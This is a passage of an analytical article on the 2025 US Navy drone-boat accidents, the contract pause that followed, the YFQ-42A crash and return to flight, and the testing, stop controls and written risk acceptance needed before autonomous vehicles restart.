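If the tow line was shorter than 80 metres, the software had an instruction it could not carry out, because each burst of speed would have dragged the towboat along and the distance could never grow to 80 metres. This may explain the drone's dash and some of its swerving, but not its turn back towards the towboat, for which Manson found no clear reason.

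The captain could see the danger but had no way to send a stop command. None of these accounts describes anyone ashore sending one either, although three minutes passed, enough time for a boat at 22 knots to cover two kilometres. Another captain protected the man in the water by putting his own boat in the way.

The dock operator's error, which Manson calls a "fat-finger mistake", can't be the whole cause. Disabling a lock allows the autonomy to come on but doesn't switch it on, and she writes that it "had somehow turned on". Perhaps the software had been requesting control all along and got it when the lock opened, or perhaps there was a second command. A better lock would make either less likely to matter, but it wouldn't fix a software fault. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both this accident and a later one involved human error and software failures, including breakdowns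 in communication between the boats' own systems and the external autonomy software.

Manson is also the only source for the specific corrections. Engineers added a physical button to the drone boats to block accidental commands and made the boats display their mode prominently, which addresses mode confusion. Rival companies were to begin sharing safety lessons. L3Harris said in a statement that the operator who caused the problem did not work for the company.

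The button is a real improvement if the autonomy can't start until somebody presses it, because a person at a distant console can't do that by mistake. But neither the button nor the display would necessarily let a towboat's captain stop a drone that had already started. He would need a handheld stop control, or at least a quick way to release the tow line. (Releasing it would save his boat but leave the drone loose in a harbour.)

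Information about an accident like this can be slow to reach people who could learn from it. The AI Incident Database's public record, *Incident 1561* (2026), dates from a year after the accident. It draws on the 2025 press coverage and does not mention the safety lock.

### The collision in July and the paused contract

In the second accident, in July, a moving drone boat collided with a stalled one during a separate Navy test. From video, The Maritime Executive identified the stalled boat as apparently a Saronic Corsair and the other as a GARC, the BlackSea type that later attacked the *Peleliu*. The GARC approached at high speed, hit a wave before the impact and appeared to continue on its course afterwards.

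Operators already knew the Corsair had a problem, because they were trying to fix its software when the GARC hit it. How long they had been trying is not public. At 22 knots, a GARC covers about 340 metres in half a minute, and the alert operator in the earlier example needed about 120 metres to halt a drone boat. Even half a minute's warning could therefore have been enough to prevent the collision, if operators had stopped the other boats before working on the software.

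After the collision, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon unit that had acquired technology for the tests, indefinitely paused a contract with L3Harris worth close to $20 million. Reuters attributed this to two people familiar with the matter. DIU declined to comment, and an L3Harris executive said the company stood behind the safety of its product. Reuters did not establish whether the collision caused the pause or whose software was controlling the two boats. The towing accident, which involved L3Harris software according to Manson, may have contributed as much to the pause. It is unclear whether the contract later resumed.

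Pausing a contract doesn't necessarily stop any boats, because software the supplier has already delivered can keep running, and so can a competitor's software with the same weakness. The pause gives the supplier a strong reason to find the fault, but also a reason to argue that someone else caused it.

### Whether the first stand-down could have prevented the collision

A stand-down that dealt only with the towing accident would not have prevented the collision, because a button that blocks accidental commands to a boat under tow would not keep a fast boat from hitting a stalled one.

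A broader stand-down might have prevented the July accident. In both accidents, one boat behaved unexpectedly while others were close by, so a rule to halt every other boat before diagnosing the fault would have been useful. The organisers had reason to consider this, because more than a dozen drone boats had idled among other vessels in May. NAVWAR has not published the procedures it added in June. They may have included such a rule, and the people involved in July may have broken it or never received it. The stand-down covered everyone in the June activity, but may not have covered the people in a separate test.

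The two accidents may also have had a common cause. The person who spoke to Reuters suggested that poor communication between onboard and external software contributed to both. If so, a longer halt to investigate the first accident might have exposed the problem before the second. But this account comes from one anonymous source, and the description is vague enough to fit many different faults.

Grounding every GARC until investigators had finished would have prevented this collision if the grounding had lasted into July, because the moving boat was a GARC. The Replicator programme would also have lost weeks of testing shortly before its August deadline. That loss would have been hard to justify if the cause was an accidental command, but easier if nobody could explain why the autonomy had turned on.

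### A combat drone's return to flight

The YFQ-42A, a jet drone that General Atomics builds for the US Air Force, had a more orderly restart in 2026. It is part of the Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, whose drones are meant to fly alongside crewed fighters and take direction from their pilots. On 6 April, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after taking off from a company airport in the Californian desert. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. The type flew again on 20 May, more than six weeks later, according to Defense One (2026).

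General Atomics appears to have ordered the halt to YFQ-42A flight tests. Its *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident* (2026) announced the pause without saying who ordered it, but Defense One's *General Atomics pauses drone wingman flight tests after crash* (2026) attributed the order to the company.

The Air Force and the company reviewed the crash together. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) blames an autopilot miscalculation of the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. An autopilot can use these figures to work out how far to move the control surfaces. In a stable aircraft, the tendency to bring the nose back after a disturbance grows with the distance between the centre of gravity and a point behind it, called the neutral point. Suppose the software assumes a distance of 20 centimetres but the real distance is 10. The same movement of the control surfaces then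 changes the aircraft's angle to the airflow by about twice as much as the software expects, so the autopilot overcorrects. Just after take-off, there is little height in which to recover. (The numbers are invented, and the company's announcement does not give the real error.)

Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* reported that the fault came from a new autopilot developed for the YFQ-42A prototype. General Atomics therefore presumably had no need to ground its older drones. The autopilot is separate from the mission software, or "AI pilot", that other companies are developing, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026). Switching off the AI pilot would therefore not have corrected the autopilot underneath it.

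General Atomics said that unnamed "technical authorities" had endorsed the corrected software. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the programme for the Air Force, publicly associated himself with the decision, telling reporters that "we" had cleared the aircraft to fly. The public knows less than this about the drone boats. But neither Helfrich nor the company said which risks remained or whether anyone had retested the means of ending a flight.

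Later flights give the correction some support. *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) reported on 1 December that a YFQ-42A had fired an AIM-120 missile from its internal bay at a digital target over the Mojave Desert. The missile weighs roughly 350 pounds, so launching it causes a sudden change in the aircraft's weight and can shift its centre of gravity, the two quantities in the original miscalculation. A single launch is little evidence, but it tests the correction harder than a flight in which the weight changes slowly as fuel burns.

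### What a restart should require

Before a restart, investigators should ideally know the cause of the accident, including why each barrier that should have prevented it failed. Sometimes they know only part of this. In November 2023 a crewed V-22 Osprey crashed off Japan on a training flight, killing eight airmen, and the US military grounded its Ospreys. Naval Air Systems Command cleared them to fly again in March 2024. By then officials knew which part had failed and how, but not why, so they added inspections and other precautions. In December 2024 the services paused flights again after a similar weakness in the metal turned up in another Osprey. Restarting without a full explanation can be defensible, particularly when units need the aircraft for operations, but the precautions then have to cover several possible causes. It is harder to justify for a drone boat in an exercise, since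 people can usually wait for it.

Engineers then need to test the correction by recreating the accident. For the June accident, they could tow a drone across empty water, with nobody on the towboat's deck and a stop control in its wheelhouse, then resend the mistaken message. They should first try this with the old software and lock. If the drone doesn't start, they haven't reproduced the fault, and a test in which it doesn't start after the correction proves little.

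Counting uneventful runs is much less informative. If the fault originally appeared once in 200 tows and the correction did nothing, there would still be a 78% chance (0.995^50) of 50 tows in a row without the fault. Engineers would need about 600 fault-free tows to bring that chance down to 5%.

Crews also need to retest the stop function after any software correction, even if the stop function played no part in the accident. After the June accident, the test should have included a stop command sent from a towboat, since the towboat captain was in the most danger and had no control.

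Finally, a named person with enough authority should accept the remaining risk in writing. The document should list what is still unknown and any limits on the restart. Officials move on, and a successor can't review the decision if the reasons for it were never written down. *Navy removes the head of its drone program* (Barrett, 2026) reports that in May 2025 the Navy removed Rear Admiral Kevin Smith from the office that bought its drone boats, and that in August 2026 it removed the head of its robotic and autonomous systems portfolio eight months after her appointment. Smith left before either accident, and the second removal is not evidence of what caused them.

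These requirements take time, and there are respectable arguments for hurrying. Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight* reports Helfrich as saying that the response to the crash supported the Air Force's choice to accept risk in testing rather than in operations so that it could field the aircraft sooner. That is reasonable where a failed test destroys only a drone over empty desert, but it is harder to apply in a harbour with a person at the other end of the tow line.

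Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who led the Pentagon's Project Maven, held the more extreme view that using AI in combat before it was ready was the only way to improve it, Manson reports in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*. Real use does reveal faults that engineers would never think to look for. But a boat that restarts with a known fault uncorrected will often repeat the accident, which teaches crews little.

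A rough calculation can show how much a delay reduces the risk of a repeat. Suppose the fault appears once in 200 runs when uncorrected, the team is 60% confident in its correction, and 100 runs remain in the programme. The chance of a repeat is 0.4 × (1 − 0.995^100), or about 16%. If another week of testing raises the team's confidence to 90%, the chance falls to about 4%. An exercise director can then weigh a lost week against a 12-point drop in the risk of capsizing someone's boat, which is clearer than weighing safety against the schedule in general terms.

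Planners can also reduce the pressure to restart before any accident happens. During the YFQ-42A's pause, the Air Force went ahead with an exercise using a competing drone, Anduril's YFQ-44A, and General Atomics continued its ground tests. The Air Force could therefore wait, although General Atomics still had a reason to hurry because a production decision was due by the end of September.

Another way to ease the pressure is to restart in stages, so that crews regain some training before everyone is satisfied. The first runs might use one boat at low speed, with no charge and nobody inside the separation distance. Later runs could add speed, other boats and finally explosives. The GARC's return broadly followed this order. In June 2026 a Navy unit used the boats for simulated attacks on allied ships at BALTOPS, a NATO exercise, according to The Maritime Executive. In July it sent one with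 a live charge into the *Peleliu*. The Navy has not said whether the 2025 accidents influenced that order.
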